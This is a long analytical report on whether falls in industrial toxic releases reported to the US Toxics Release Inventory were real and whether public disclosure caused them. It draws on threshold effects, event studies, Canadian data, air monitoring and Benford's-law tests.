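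The first well-known attempt to find such cases was *Phantom Reductions* (August 1990), which Poje and Horowitz wrote for the National Wildlife Federation, an environmental group. They compared the 1987 and 1988 records of 29 major companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Report on Toxics Draws Fire* (1990) gave their most striking example: the aluminium company Alcoa had lowered the reported emissions of three plants by 763 million pounds by reclassifying the substances. That is about an eighth of the roughly 6 billion pounds that all plants reported for 1987. Alcoa's chairman, Paul O'Neill, accused the group of "malicious, deliberate misrepresentation" at its own news conference.

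Even if the Federation was right about Alcoa, the case does not affect the 46% figure, because that figure starts from 1988 and leaves out any drop between the 1987 and 1988 reports. The case matters for claims that start from 1987, such as the Chemical Manufacturers Association's statement that its members had cut their reported releases by 35% between 1987 and 1990.

Another campaign group, the Citizens Fund, looked at the 50 plants that reported the largest reductions between 1988 and 1989. According to Orum, only 13 of them could attribute the drop to investment in pollution prevention or control. This is limited evidence that the overall fall happened only on paper. The largest drops in any year are the most likely to include reclassified waste and corrected errors, so these 50 plants do not represent the rest. A plant can also cut its releases without investing, for instance by keeping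 lids on its solvent tanks.

Riley and colleagues (1994), in *Assessment and Changes in Reported TRI Releases and Transfers*, avoided the first of these problems by choosing plants at random. They telephoned 1,206 plants and asked how much of the change in their figures between 1989 and 1990 came from source reduction, changes in production and changes in measurement. They weighted the answers to represent each industry and the country as a whole. Source reduction had the largest effect and accounted for at least 45% of the net reduction.

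Some of the other 55% came from falls in production, so it was not all on paper. Each of the three factors also raised the figures at some plants and lowered them at others. If new methods added 100 million pounds at some plants and removed 110 million at others, the net effect would be a fall of only 10 million pounds, even though 210 million pounds of reported change did not reflect any change in pollution. As in EPA's site surveys, changes that cancel out nationally can still distort the figures for a single plant.

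The answers came from the plants themselves, and a manager asked why releases fell has an obvious reason to mention new equipment first. EPA's site surveyors had a plant's records to work from, but a telephone interviewer has only the manager's account. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994), a review of EPA's voluntary programmes to cut toxic releases, found that the reported reductions were hard to validate and that some were temporary or only on paper.

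### Production and recycling

Four years later, *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (Natan and Miller, 1998) described another telephone survey, by the Hampshire Research Institute. The survey separated reductions due to changes in how plants operated from those due to changes in how much they made. It also asked about production-related waste, which is all the chemical waste a plant manages, including what it releases.

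The wider measure matters because a plant can lower its reported releases by sending the same waste somewhere else. Suppose a metal plater ships 50,000 pounds of sludge to a landfill each year, which counts as a release. If it sends the sludge to a metal recycler instead, its reported releases fall by 50,000 pounds. The reduction is real if the recycler recovers the metal, but it is only on paper if the recycler just labels the sludge as recycled. Before the forms covered recycling, the sludge would have disappeared from the data. Now the plant reports it in another part of the form, where researchers can at least find it.

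Graham and Miller's figures show that manufacturers' releases fell by 28% between 1991 and 1999, while their total production-related waste rose by 5%. Recycling rose by 12% and treatment by 24%. On the whole, then, manufacturers released less because they handled their waste differently, not because they created less of it. They did create less waste per unit of output, since US manufacturing production grew by 48% over the same years.

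Prices can also shift waste from recycling to disposal. Between 1995 and 1998, disposal of metals on land rose by 185 million pounds, while the amount sent away for recycling fell by 169 million. EPA staff contacted some of the plants responsible and learned that they had switched to landfills after a major recycler raised its prices. The extra disposal was real, but it did not mean the plants had become more wasteful.

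In a small category, a few plants can cause much of a trend. Three pulp and paper mills accounted for 40% of the total fall in discharges to water after 1988, because they released over 10 million pounds less methanol. All three reductions were real, but only one came from pollution controls, which the mill installed under a legal settlement with EPA. Of the other two mills, one had closed and the other was running below capacity for lack of demand.

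### Dropping below the threshold

A plant that uses slightly less of a chemical can stop reporting it. A workshop that cleans metal parts might use 10,500 pounds of a listed solvent one year and release 2,000 pounds of it. If it uses 9,900 pounds the next year, just under the 10,000-pound threshold, it files no form and its reported release falls to zero. If it still loses the same share of the solvent, its real release is about 1,890 pounds, so the data show a 100% reduction when the real one was about 6%.

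The national data cannot show how often plants drop below the reporting threshold, because plants do not report how much of a chemical they use. Massachusetts collects this information under a 1989 state law. *What do we really know?* (Bennear 2008) uses the state's data to estimate how much of the reported decline could come from plants dropping below the threshold. An earlier draft, under the name Lori Snyder, in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004) explains the method in detail.

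In Massachusetts, 1,092 plants filed 23,200 chemical reports between 1990 and 1999. In 3,758 cases, a plant reported a chemical one year and not the next. The state's form has an optional question asking why, and plants answered it in about a third of these cases. In two-thirds of those answers, plants said they still used the chemical, but in an amount below the reporting threshold. In only about a fifth, they said they had not used it that year, had replaced it or had eliminated it.

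Bennear had to predict the reason for the cases without an answer. In the draft, Bennear fits a statistical model to the plants that did answer, using how far each had been above the threshold, how much it had released, its industry and the year. Plants that had been close to the threshold were more likely to have dropped below it and kept using the chemical. Bennear assigns this reason to 72% of the unexplained cases, those where the model gives it a probability above 50%.

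It then uses three alternative assumptions about what those plants released after they stopped reporting. The first is that they released nothing, which anyone who adds up the published figures implicitly assumes. The second is that they released the last amount they had reported every year from then on. The third is that their releases shrank at the average rate for plants that kept reporting, which was 5% a year for total releases and 20% for on-site releases. For the invented workshop, total releases in the first year after it stopped reporting would be zero, 2,000 and 1,900 pounds respectively.

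| Assumed releases after a plant drops below the threshold | Fall in total releases, 1991–1999 | Fall in on-site releases, 1990–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 75.7% |
| Shrinking at the average rate | 36.4% | 68.2% |
| Last reported amount, for ever | 30.9% | 43.1% |

The often-quoted result, that the thresholds may account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts, is the worst case and comes from comparing the top and bottom rows. With the middle assumption, the share is about a third for total releases and a tenth for on-site releases. If the draft counts only the plants that said they had dropped below the threshold, the share is at most 15% for total releases and 17% for on-site releases.

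The assumption that releases never fall has some support. In 287 cases, a plant dropped below the threshold and later resumed reporting the chemical, with releases averaging 796 pounds more than when it had stopped. But those plants resumed reporting because their use of the chemical had risen, and plants that stayed below the threshold for good may have kept cutting their releases.

Another feature of the method pushes the estimate up. It counts missing releases only at plants that once reported, so it starts with none in 1990 and adds more each year. It omits the 1990 releases of plants that were below the reporting threshold then and grew past it later. Including those releases would raise the starting total and show a larger true decline.

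The fall in total releases depends heavily on the starting year. Measured from 1990 instead of 1991, total releases fell by 36.7% as reported, but by only 0.6% in the worst case. 1991 is the draft's preferred starting year because reported off-site transfers jumped between the two years. The draft's total includes waste sent off-site for recycling, which was new on the 1991 forms, so the jump may have happened only on paper. At the workshop where Snyder presented the draft, John Dombrowski, an official in EPA's inventory programme, pointed out that the agency's own total excludes recycling. This problem doesn't affect the figures for on-site releases, which fell by 43% even in the worst case.

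Comparisons between plants are less reliable than trends. The draft sorts plants into four equal groups by their reported releases each year and then adds the missing amounts. In the worst case, 45% of the plants move to a different group. Of the plants that had seemed to be in the cleanest quarter, 66% did not belong there, compared with 24% for the dirtiest quarter. A list of a state's dirtiest plants is therefore more reliable than a list of its cleanest. A plant with a low reported total may be using several chemicals in amounts just under the threshold.

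These percentages can't be applied to the whole country. The average Massachusetts plant reported about 23,000 pounds of releases a year and the average plant elsewhere about 166,000, so plants in other states may be further from the threshold. Massachusetts also pressed its plants to use less of each chemical, which would send more of them below the threshold. But its thresholds are lower than the federal ones for many chemicals, so a plant there has to cut its use further before it can stop reporting.

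The one piece of national evidence comes from the reports for 2001, when EPA lowered the threshold for lead to 100 pounds. The number of plants reporting lead rose from 1,997 to 8,444, and reported releases rose by 69 million pounds, to 443 million. Plants that had not reported lead the year before accounted for 33.5 million pounds of the new total, or less than 8%. For lead, at least, the national total had been a fair guide to how much was released, even though the old threshold had left out three-quarters of the plants and so gave a poor picture of where.

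Dombrowski said his office had often wondered what plants were releasing in the years when they did not report. Snyder had suggested adding the Massachusetts question to the federal form or removing the thresholds, but Dombrowski said "that's not going to happen". EPA was looking for ways to reduce the paperwork, and one option was to raise the thresholds.

### The 2006 short-form rule

In December 2006, EPA issued a rule that let more plants file Form A, the short form, which names a chemical but gives no quantities. Plants could already use it for most chemicals if their annual waste of the chemical, including releases, was no more than 500 pounds. The new rule raised this limit to 5,000 pounds, of which up to 2,000 could be releases. The invented workshop, which released 2,000 pounds of solvent, could then have removed that figure from the database without cutting its solvent use, provided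 it had no more than 3,000 pounds of other solvent waste.

EPA estimated that the rule would affect less than 1% of the total pounds released. In *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), GAO did not dispute this but considered it the wrong measure. By GAO's count, plants could stop giving details in more than 22,000 of nearly 90,000 reports, and over 3,500 plants would not have to give details for any chemical. People living near those plants would still know that a factory handled a chemical, but no longer how much of it was released.

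GAO also criticised how EPA had made the rule. The White House budget office had pressed EPA to cut paperwork by the end of 2006, and EPA rushed the rule without completing the economic analysis that its own guidelines required. EPA estimated that industry would save about $6 million a year, which GAO thought was probably too high. The attorneys general of 12 states and EPA's Science Advisory Board had warned that the changes would take away useful information. EPA rejected GAO's recommendation to evaluate the costs and benefits more fully, so GAO suggested that Congress consider reversing the rule. Congress reversed it in 2009.

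Fewer plants switched to the short form than GAO had feared. An EPA table, *TRI On-site and Off-site Disposal or Other Releases, 2006-2007* (2008), lists 12,484 short forms for 2006, the first year under the rule, and the totals imply about 11,700 for 2007. Some of those would have been short forms under the old limit too. Plants must therefore have kept filing the long form for at least 9,500 of the 22,000 reports they could have shortened. The rule can explain very little of any national decline, although it could have erased a particular plant's whole record.

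### What remains of the decline

Most of the decline to 1999 remains after the threshold correction. If the worst case for Massachusetts held for the whole country, the 46% fall would shrink to about 28%. If the threshold accounted for 15% of the fall, the corrected fall would be 39%. These figures give only a rough sense of scale, since Massachusetts is an unusual state. They may also understate the real decline, because missing releases build up over time. In Massachusetts, missing releases were less than 5% of reported total releases in 1991 and, in the worst case, 57% by 1999. Nationally, most of the fall had happened by 1993, before that many could have built up.

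In *What we Know About Toxic Polluter Behavior from the TRI*, Bui followed 119 oil refineries and a fixed set of chemicals for 17 years and still found large reductions in reported releases. New plants and additions to the chemical list can't explain these reductions.

Changes in how plants estimated their releases are harder to rule out. They were probably most common in the early years, when plants were new to the task and reported releases were falling fastest. Riley and colleagues found that source reduction explained at least 45% of the net fall in 1990, which is reassuring, but the finding covers only that year and relies on plants' own reports. No one has put an upper limit on the reductions that came only from new estimation methods, as Bennear did for thresholds. To do that, researchers would need the calculations behind each year's figure, which plants keep in their own files.

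## Did publishing the figures make firms pollute less?

Even the real part of the decline may have had little to do with publication. *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (Cohen 2001) credited the inventory with a significant voluntary fall in releases. But over the same years Congress tightened the Clean Air Act, and many states passed their own pollution laws. Section 313 does not limit releases, so publishing the figures can reduce pollution only if someone reacts to them.

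### Who might react, and how

Investors might sell shares in a company whose releases are higher than they expected, because they fear lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers. If so, those companies' share prices should fall on the day EPA publishes the data, and the companies whose shares fall most should cut their releases the most afterwards.

Neighbours might complain, campaign or sue, and newspapers might name the worst polluters. If this pressure works, plants would cut pollution more where residents are well organised and there are more local papers. They would also concentrate on cutting what the public can see, even if that means moving waste somewhere less visible.

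Companies may also dislike looking worse than their rivals. In that case, the plants that release the most for their size should make the largest cuts. Publishing every year should matter more than publishing once, because it takes several years of data to tell which plants are improving.

Managers might learn something from filling in the form, even if the public never saw the figures. Many had no reason to add up their losses before 1987, although the company had paid for any solvent that evaporated. If this kind of learning led to reductions, plants would have started cutting releases as soon as they had calculated them, beginning with changes that saved money.

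Finally, regulators may use the figures to decide which plants to inspect and what to regulate next, and plants may cut pollution early to avoid this. If so, the cuts should come mainly in the places and chemicals where regulation is likely. Regulation that would have come without the figures produces much the same pattern, so researchers have trouble separating the two effects.

Harrison and Antweiler (1999), in *Environmental Regulation vs. Environmental Information*, also considered pressure from customers and employees. Customers would have to connect a factory in a database with a product on a shelf, which is hard even for those who care. Harrison and Antweiler found little evidence that unionised workers put more pressure on their employers to cut releases.

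### What happened to share prices

EPA published the first figures on 19 June 1989. Economists used event studies to see whether investors cared. An event study compares a company's share price on the day of some news with the price expected from the movement of the whole market. The difference is the abnormal return.

In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) applied this method to the publicly traded companies that had reported. Their abnormal returns were negative on average, and they lost an average of $4.1 million each in stock value on the day. For a company worth $1 billion, that is a fall of about 0.4%. Hamilton also found that newspaper and magazine journalists were more likely to write about a company's toxic releases if its figures were high.

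Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, identified the firms whose share prices fell most on the day the figures came out. According to Harrison and Antweiler's summary, these firms cut their releases more over the next three years than their peers did. This is what we would expect if pressure from investors led firms to pollute less.

Both studies are weaker because they rely on figures the companies produced themselves. This matters less for Hamilton's result, because investors were reacting to a published number whether or not it was right. But Konar and Cohen measured the response by the companies' later reports. A company that lost money by publishing a high figure has a reason to publish a lower one, and it can do so either by installing a new valve to cut its releases or by changing the emission factor it uses to estimate them.

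Honest mistakes could also make it look as if pressure from investors had led firms to pollute less. Suppose a company counts the chemicals it bought as chemicals it released, as Boeing later did, and so overstates its first-year releases tenfold. Its shares fall on the news, its staff find the error, and its next report shows a 90% cut even though its actual releases haven't changed.

Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, found another problem with the usual calculation, which treats each company as a separate piece of evidence. EPA publishes everyone's figures on the same day, and anything else that moves the market that day moves many share prices together, so fifty companies may provide little more evidence than one. In 1990, for example, oil companies had positive abnormal returns on the day of publication, which was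 also the day OPEC, the oil exporters' group, announced a price increase.

Bui repeated the test on about 50 oil companies that reported to the inventory each year and about 30 that did not. With the usual method, the reporting companies had an abnormal return of about −0.7% on the first day of publication. Bui then treated each group as a single portfolio, which largely avoids the problem. The reporting companies' returns differed significantly from zero on only four of 50 days around the announcements, two up and two down, and chance alone would produce two or three such days.

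This does not overturn Hamilton's result for industry as a whole. The effect is hard to detect among oil companies because the price of crude can mask any reaction to news about toxic releases. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013), an event study of three highly polluting industries, found that investors' reactions varied by industry. But Hamilton's and Konar and Cohen's calculations share the flaw, so their results are less certain than they first appeared.

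Even a real fall in share prices would not show what investors feared. Harrison and Antweiler point out that if investors feared new regulation or lawsuits, disclosure worked only because the government backed it. The companies' response may not have helped the environment much either. Harrison and Antweiler also report that Khanna and colleagues (1998) found that chemical companies with abnormal losses released less on their own sites but sent more waste elsewhere for disposal, so the total did not fall.

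### Why there is no clean comparison

Researchers cannot run the obvious test on the original inventory, which would be to compare plants that had to report with similar plants that did not, before and after reporting began. Manufacturers across the country began reporting in the same year. Plants below the reporting thresholds might have served as the comparison, but they filed no figures. Nobody had tracked toxic releases before 1987, so researchers can't tell whether releases were already falling. Even the first year's data are of little use, because researchers widely regard them as unreliable.

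Other disclosure rules are easier to study. *The impacts of the "right to know"*, for example, examines a 1996 law that made water suppliers send their customers annual reports on contaminants and violations. The paper's data on violations at 517 Massachusetts water systems go back to 1990, so the researchers could see how the systems performed before the reports began.

The inventory's expansion partly gets around the problem. In 2000 EPA published the first figures from power stations, mines and the other newly added industries, and Moulton, Sanders and Wentland used the release as a natural experiment. The new plants had no earlier inventory figures either, but records of nearby house prices go back further, so economists can check whether prices changed when the data came out.

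Sanders found that the additional data led households to revise their beliefs about local pollution. Bui and Mayer had earlier found no significant effect of reported releases on house prices in Massachusetts. Evidence of this kind can show that residents learned something new from the figures, but not that the plants then polluted less.

Most other researchers have compared plants that all had to report but faced different pressures. These comparisons can show what makes disclosure work better or worse, but not how much the plants would have polluted without it.

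### Refineries

Bui's main study applied this approach to oil refineries from 1987 to 1995, linking their inventory reports to confidential census records of what each refinery bought and made. Refineries are convenient to study because there are few of them and they all start from crude oil, so they have little scope to swap a listed chemical for an unlisted one.

The census records show that lower output does not explain the fall in releases. Refinery output rose from 14.6 million to 16 million barrels a day, and refineries shifted towards petrol and jet fuel, which should have raised releases. Between 1987 and 1992 they used more of three major groups of toxic materials, yet reported releasing between 1.7% and 22% less of them. Bui concluded that the improvement was real. However, the release figures were still the refineries' own estimates, so the census records cannot rule out that reported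 releases fell because estimation methods changed.

To separate the effects of disclosure from those of regulation, Bui divided the states into three groups. Some had only the federal inventory. Others added measures such as extra reporting, technical help or grants, but set no targets. The rest set statewide goals for cutting listed chemicals, ranging from 10% to 70%. Refineries in the second group did no better than those in the first, though the extra reporting and support should have helped if information alone drove the cuts.

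Bui found that, after adjusting for each refinery's starting level, refineries in states with targets released about 7.7 pounds less per year for each barrel of daily capacity than refineries in other states. The average was 8.8 pounds. Refineries in states with targets had started out much dirtier, which left them more room to improve, and a state target also gives them a reason to report a lower figure. But they also released less after their states adopted targets than before, which is harder to explain by differences between states.

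Bui's other comparison used rules unrelated to the inventory. Counties that fail national standards for ordinary air pollutants, such as sulphur dioxide, face stricter rules on those pollutants. A county's toxic releases do not affect whether it fails. Refineries in these counties released 1.24 pounds less toxic air pollution per barrel of daily capacity than refineries elsewhere, compared with an average of 5.8 pounds. Refineries that spent more on running controls for ordinary air pollution also released less toxic pollution, although the effect was small. Public pressure may explain part of the difference between counties, since those with bad air are often urban and have more neighbours to complain.

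Bui concluded that disclosure may have contributed to the decline but did not cause it alone. Its most likely contribution was prompting states to regulate.

In a 17-year study of refineries, Bui (2012) explains why researchers can't isolate the effect of disclosure by excluding regulated chemicals and crediting disclosure with any fall in releases of the others. When fuel rules limited benzene in petrol, for example, refiners changed their inputs and processes, which could also change their releases of chemicals the rules didn't cover.

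EPA's 33/50 programme shows how easy it is to credit the wrong policy for a fall in releases. In 1991 the agency began asking more than 6,000 companies to voluntarily cut their releases of 17 common chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Releases had fallen by more than half by 1994, a year ahead of the target. But the Clean Air Act also regulated all 17 chemicals as hazardous air pollutants.

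### Canada's inventory

Canada set up a similar inventory in 1993. The on-site releases that plants reported fell by 37% in three years, which at first looked like an even faster success. Harrison and Antweiler examined the reports of roughly 2,300 plants for 1993 to 1998 to see where the reductions had come from.

Ten plants accounted for 73% of the reduction among those that reported throughout. One of them, a Quebec paint-pigment factory owned by Kronos Canada, accounted for about half. It had changed its process after federal and provincial authorities took enforcement action. Many of the other large reductions came from pulp and paper mills, the only industry that faced new national discharge rules in those years. Harrison and Antweiler therefore recalculated the trend without Kronos and the mills.

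| Plants included | On-site releases, 1993 (tonnes) | On-site releases, 1998 (tonnes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plants | 226,068 | 159,424 | −30% |
| Plants that reported throughout | 207,229 | 130,240 | −37% |
| The same, without Kronos and pulp and paper | 104,637 | 112,248 | +7% |

This is strong evidence that regulation produced most of the headline fall, but weaker evidence that disclosure did nothing. The remaining plants might have increased their releases by more than 7% if nobody had published the figures, and there is no earlier data to show whether their releases were already rising or falling.

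Harrison and Antweiler also compared plants by how much of their pollution was covered by Canada's main environmental protection law. Among large and heavily polluting plants, those releasing regulated chemicals cut their releases more than similar plants that did not release them. Plants releasing chemicals that the government had judged toxic but not yet regulated made considerably smaller cuts. In Canada, then, the threat of regulation was much less effective than regulation itself. The threat may be more effective in the United States, where regulators have been more willing to go to court.

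The plants that released the most per employee made the largest cuts, which fits the idea that companies dislike looking worse than their rivals. But regulators also have good reason to pursue those plants. Some of the pattern may be a statistical effect too, because a plant with an unusually high figure one year, perhaps through an accident or an error, will probably report less the next.

### Neighbours, newspapers and managers

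If public pressure makes firms pollute less, releases should fall more where the pressure is stronger. Kraft, Abel and Stephan tested this in a paper for EPA's 2004 workshop, using 11,353 US plants that reported for both 1991 and 1997. For 40 states, they compared the number of plants whose releases had fallen with the number whose releases had risen. The strongest predictor of how well a state did was the share of residents who belonged to conservation groups. States with less polarised politics also did better.

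The same factors were poor predictors of which states' plants created less total waste. This fits the public-pressure route, because newspapers and campaigners pay attention to releases, while few people look up how much waste a plant recycled or treated. Plants also seem to have improved more on releases, the figure the public was watching, than on total waste. In the average state, 134 plants had cut their releases and 99 had increased them, while 119 had cut their total waste and 126 had increased it.

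With only 40 states, it is hard to know what caused what. States with many conservation members may also have stricter regulators or cleaner industries, and the study has no data on releases from before the inventory began. Kraft and colleagues called the results "suggestive rather than conclusive".

*Press and Leaks* (Campa 2012) examined the press more directly, using data on 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009. Plants with more newspapers nearby received more coverage of their emissions. Campa theorizes that companies cut emissions in advance because they fear this coverage will put off customers. A plant near many newspapers may therefore have a reason to cut its emissions even if no reporter writes about it, but it also has a reason to report a lower figure.

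Little evidence isolates the effect of managers learning from their own figures. Kraft and colleagues suggest that state right-to-know programmes may have helped plants to measure their own performance. Harrison and Antweiler report that researchers studying an Indonesian disclosure programme concluded that one of its main benefits was that firms found ways to cut costs.

In a larger study, *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases* (2015), Ranson, Cox and colleagues examined 334,000 source reduction projects that plants reported between 1991 and 2012. They compared releases of each targeted chemical with releases of other chemicals at the same plant, and separately with releases of the same chemical at other plants in the industry. The average project cut releases of the targeted chemical by 9% to 16% in its first year. Changing raw materials had a large effect,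 while better stock control had no detectable effect.

The design is much better than a before-and-after comparison, because a fall in production or an industry-wide rule would affect the comparison group too. But it measures the effect of the projects, not of publication, and plants may have started them for unrelated reasons. Plants also reported both the projects and the results, and a manager who has told EPA about a new solvent-saving process is unlikely to report that it failed.

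The route through regulators has the best support because it appears in detailed plant data and does not depend on share prices. Public pressure probably helped too, but nobody has measured how much.

### Turning pounds into risk

Neighbours can press a plant to cut the right chemicals only if they know which ones endanger them, and weights alone do not show this. To illustrate the problem, Dudley (2004), in *It is Time to Reevaluate the Toxic Release Inventory*, lists several alarming-sounding chemicals, including acetaldehyde and benzaldehyde, then points out that they occur naturally in a plate of fresh fruit.

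Publishing releases by weight could even encourage firms to cut the wrong chemicals, since the cheapest way to lower a total is often to remove something heavy and fairly harmless. In Canada, on-site releases fell by 30% in weight between 1993 and 1998 but rose by 9% when Harrison and Antweiler weighted them for toxicity. They could not tell whether public pressure had caused the shift toward more toxic releases or whether industry had changed what it made.

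Much therefore depends on intermediaries who turn the figures into something people can use. The campaign group Environmental Defense let people look up local factories on its Scorecard website, and ProPublica published a national map of cancer risk in *Poison in the Air* (Younes, Kofman and colleagues, 2021). Such maps also repeat plants' reporting mistakes, as happened with Boeing's chromium figures.

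Mulkey describes how publishing figures can lead to regulation. Darya Minovi, a researcher at the Union of Concerned Scientists, was mapping plants that sterilise medical equipment with ethylene oxide, a potent carcinogen. People living nearby kept asking how much the plants raised their risk of cancer, so she used EPA's estimates. Her maps, published in 2023, highlighted 23 plants that EPA had linked to elevated risk. Campaigners used them to press the government for tighter limits on the gas.

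Those maps would now be harder to make with new data, because EPA's air toxics release of April 2026 left out the cancer risk estimates. According to the Federation of American Scientists, anyone who wants to know the risk must download and analyse concentrations of nearly 200 pollutants at more than 8 million locations. That is feasible for a university department but not for most residents' groups.

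Some groups can still produce their own estimates for a particular town. In August 2026 the Environmental Integrity Project (2026), a nonprofit, sampled the air at only three residential sites in Port Neches and Groves, Texas. It found average ethylene oxide levels of 50 to 172 parts per trillion over five days. EPA's upper limit for acceptable lifetime cancer risk corresponds to 11 parts per trillion, so the levels would be 4 to 16 times too high if they were typical of the whole year. The work involved research teams from Johns Hopkins University and the company Aerodyne Research, whose participation depended on outside funding.

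## What do air monitors show when set against the reported figures?

The air samples from Port Neches were collected without the plants' involvement, unlike most of the evidence EPA uses to check the inventory. The agency's queries and site surveys start from a plant's own records, so they miss any error in a method that the plant and the checker share. An air monitor does not depend on those records. If a factory really halves its benzene releases, a monitor downwind should detect less benzene.

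Reported figures are hard to compare with monitor readings because a plant reports pounds per year, while a monitor measures concentration, the amount of a chemical in a given volume of air at one spot. A pound of vapour can produce a high reading or none, depending on the wind, the height of the vent and the distance to the monitor. Some researchers avoid converting between the two by comparing only trends. Others use a computer model to estimate the concentration the reported pounds should produce.

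### Reported drops and measured air

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions plants reported for particular chemicals with the concentrations measured at EPA's pollution monitors. The plants reported large drops in emissions, but the measured concentrations did not always fall by a similar amount.

This is what we would expect if some of the reported decline had not actually occurred. But a monitor measures a chemical from every source, so other sources can produce the same mismatch. Suppose that traffic accounts for three-quarters of the benzene at a monitor and a chemical plant for the rest. If the plant halves its releases, the reading falls by only 12.5%, and an accurate report looks exaggerated. If cleaner cars halve the benzene from traffic while the plant changes nothing, the reading falls by 37.5%, which would seem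 to support a false report of a cut at the plant.

Benzene in the 1990s may have been a case of the second kind. According to EPA's *Air Toxics*, average benzene concentrations at the agency's monitors fell 40% between 1994 and 1999, but most benzene comes from vehicles. EPA's *Nature and Sources of the Problem* reports a 47% fall at 95 urban sites between 1994 and 2000, while the agency was phasing in new emission standards for cars. These falls are therefore weak evidence of whether factories reported their benzene accurately.

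In New Jersey, reported emissions and monitored pollution both fell. Plants cut their reported air emissions by almost 77.5% after 1988, according to the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Air Toxics Improvements in New Jersey Since 1990*. The department also found that levels of 13 toxic pollutants had dropped substantially at a monitor it has run in Camden since 1989. This is mildly reassuring, but Camden has plenty of traffic, so cleaner cars could also explain part of the improvement.

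Comparing trends works best when a chemical comes almost entirely from industry and the monitor is close to one dominant plant. Few monitors are in such places. Artesia, New Mexico, for example, has about 12,000 people and a large oil refinery on its eastern edge, but no local benzene monitor.

### The first-digit test

De Marchi and Hamilton also used a test that does not require any conversion between pounds and concentrations. It looks only at the first digit of each reported number and relies on Benford's law, which gives the share of numbers in many large data sets that begin with each digit *d* from 1 to 9:

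P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

By this formula, 30.1% of the numbers begin with 1 and 4.6% with 9. The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed the pattern in 1881. *Benford's law predicted digit distribution of aggregated income taxes* (2014) recounts that he saw that the first pages of logarithm books were dirtier than the last, because people looked up numbers with low first digits more often. The physicist Frank Benford rediscovered the pattern in 1938.

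The reason is easiest to see in something that grows at a steady rate. If a plant's releases start at 100 pounds a year and grow by 10% annually, they take just over seven years to reach 200 pounds, and the figure begins with 1 until then. It later takes just over a year to go from 900 to 1,000 pounds, when it begins with 9. Growing from 100 to 1,000 pounds takes about 24 years, and the figure begins with 1 for 30.1% of that time.

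Data should follow the law when they spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, from tens to thousands and beyond, but not when something confines them to a narrow range. Adult heights in centimetres, for example, nearly all begin with 1.

De Marchi and Hamilton first examined the concentrations that EPA's monitors had measured for each chemical. If 1 was the most common first digit in those readings, 2 the next most common and so on down to 9, they expected the amounts plants reported to show a similar pattern. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not. De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not giving accurate estimates of their air emissions of these two heavily regulated chemicals.

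Rounding could produce the same failure without any dishonesty, since people round their estimates and instruments generally do not. Suppose every plant knows its release exactly but reports it to one significant figure, so that 460 pounds becomes 500 and 1,700 becomes 2,000. The last column below shows how this changes figures that had fitted Benford's law perfectly.

| First digit | Share under Benford's law | Share after rounding to one significant figure |
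|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1% | 19.8% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 22.2% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 14.6% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| 7 | 5.8% | 6.2% |
| 8 | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| 9 | 4.6% | 4.8% |

After rounding, 2 is the most common first digit, because every number from 1,500 to 1,999 is rounded up to 2,000. The figures fail the test badly, even though none is off by more than about a third. Repetition can also distort the digits, since a plant that enters 500 pounds every year for ten years adds ten 5s to the data.

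Heavy rounding and repetition are signs that plants are guessing, so De Marchi and Hamilton's conclusion that the estimates are inaccurate may well be right. *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health* (Currie and Schmieder, 2008) describes the result as under-reporting of lead and nitric acid, but a first-digit test cannot show whether the guesses are too high or too low. Lead releases could still have been falling even though the reported figures failed the test. EPA's monitors recorded a 47% drop in lead concentrations between 1994 and 1999.

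Passing the test is even weaker evidence. *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) applied it to the total releases of 7,684 plants in areas with declared flood disasters. The totals ranged from 1 pound to almost 886 million. They fitted closely, with each digit's share differing from the prediction by about a third of a percentage point on average. The paper concluded that the inventory does not contain widespread errors or manipulation.

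That conclusion does not follow, because Benford's law holds whatever the units. If a set of figures fits the law in pounds, it also fits in kilograms, and it still fits if every figure is a fifth of what it should be. The test therefore cannot detect the error that most worries the inventory's critics, which is thousands of plants using an emission factor that is too low. The paper also pooled every chemical and every kind of release, including landfill. Mixing numbers from many sources tends to produce Benford's pattern even when some of the sources do not follow it, so the paper's result is compatible with the failures for lead and nitric acid.

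Someone who knows Benford's law can also invent figures that fit it. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025) develops tests for this "Benford-savvy" manipulation and applies them to trade data. Nobody has shown that plants do this, and an environmental manager facing the July reporting deadline has easier ways to produce a low number.

Currie and Schmieder's study offers some indirect evidence that the reported figures track where and when releases rose, though not how large the releases were. They matched reported air releases between 1988 and 1999 with births in the larger US counties, which account for about three-quarters of all births. When a county's reported releases rose, its babies tended to be born earlier and weigh less. The effect was much larger for chemicals known to harm development than for other chemicals, and larger for fugitive emissions, which stay near the ground,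 than for releases from stacks. This pattern would be unlikely if the reports bore no relation to what plants released. But it would look the same if every plant had reported only a fifth of its true releases.

### Houston's missing hydrocarbons

To judge whether reported amounts are too low, researchers have to estimate how much of a chemical is in the air and work back to its sources. Texas regulators did this around Houston in the early 2000s to find out which hydrocarbons were causing the city's ozone smog. They found more of these chemicals in the air than the reported emissions could account for, and worked out correction factors for refineries and chemical plants of 5.6 for the most reactive hydrocarbons and 4.8 for a few dozen others.

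*Who's Counting?* (2004), by the Environmental Integrity Project and the Galveston-Houston Association for Smog Prevention, applied these factors nationwide to the air releases of ten hydrocarbons that 817 refineries and chemical plants reported in the 2001 inventory. Estimated benzene releases rose from 5.9 million pounds to 20.5 million, about 3.5 times the reported figure, and those of butadiene, another carcinogen, rose from 2.1 million to 11.4 million, or 5.3 times. In their summary, the groups described such increases as "four to five times". The benzene multiple is lower than the Texas method's 4.8 because the groups did not adjust other industries' reports.

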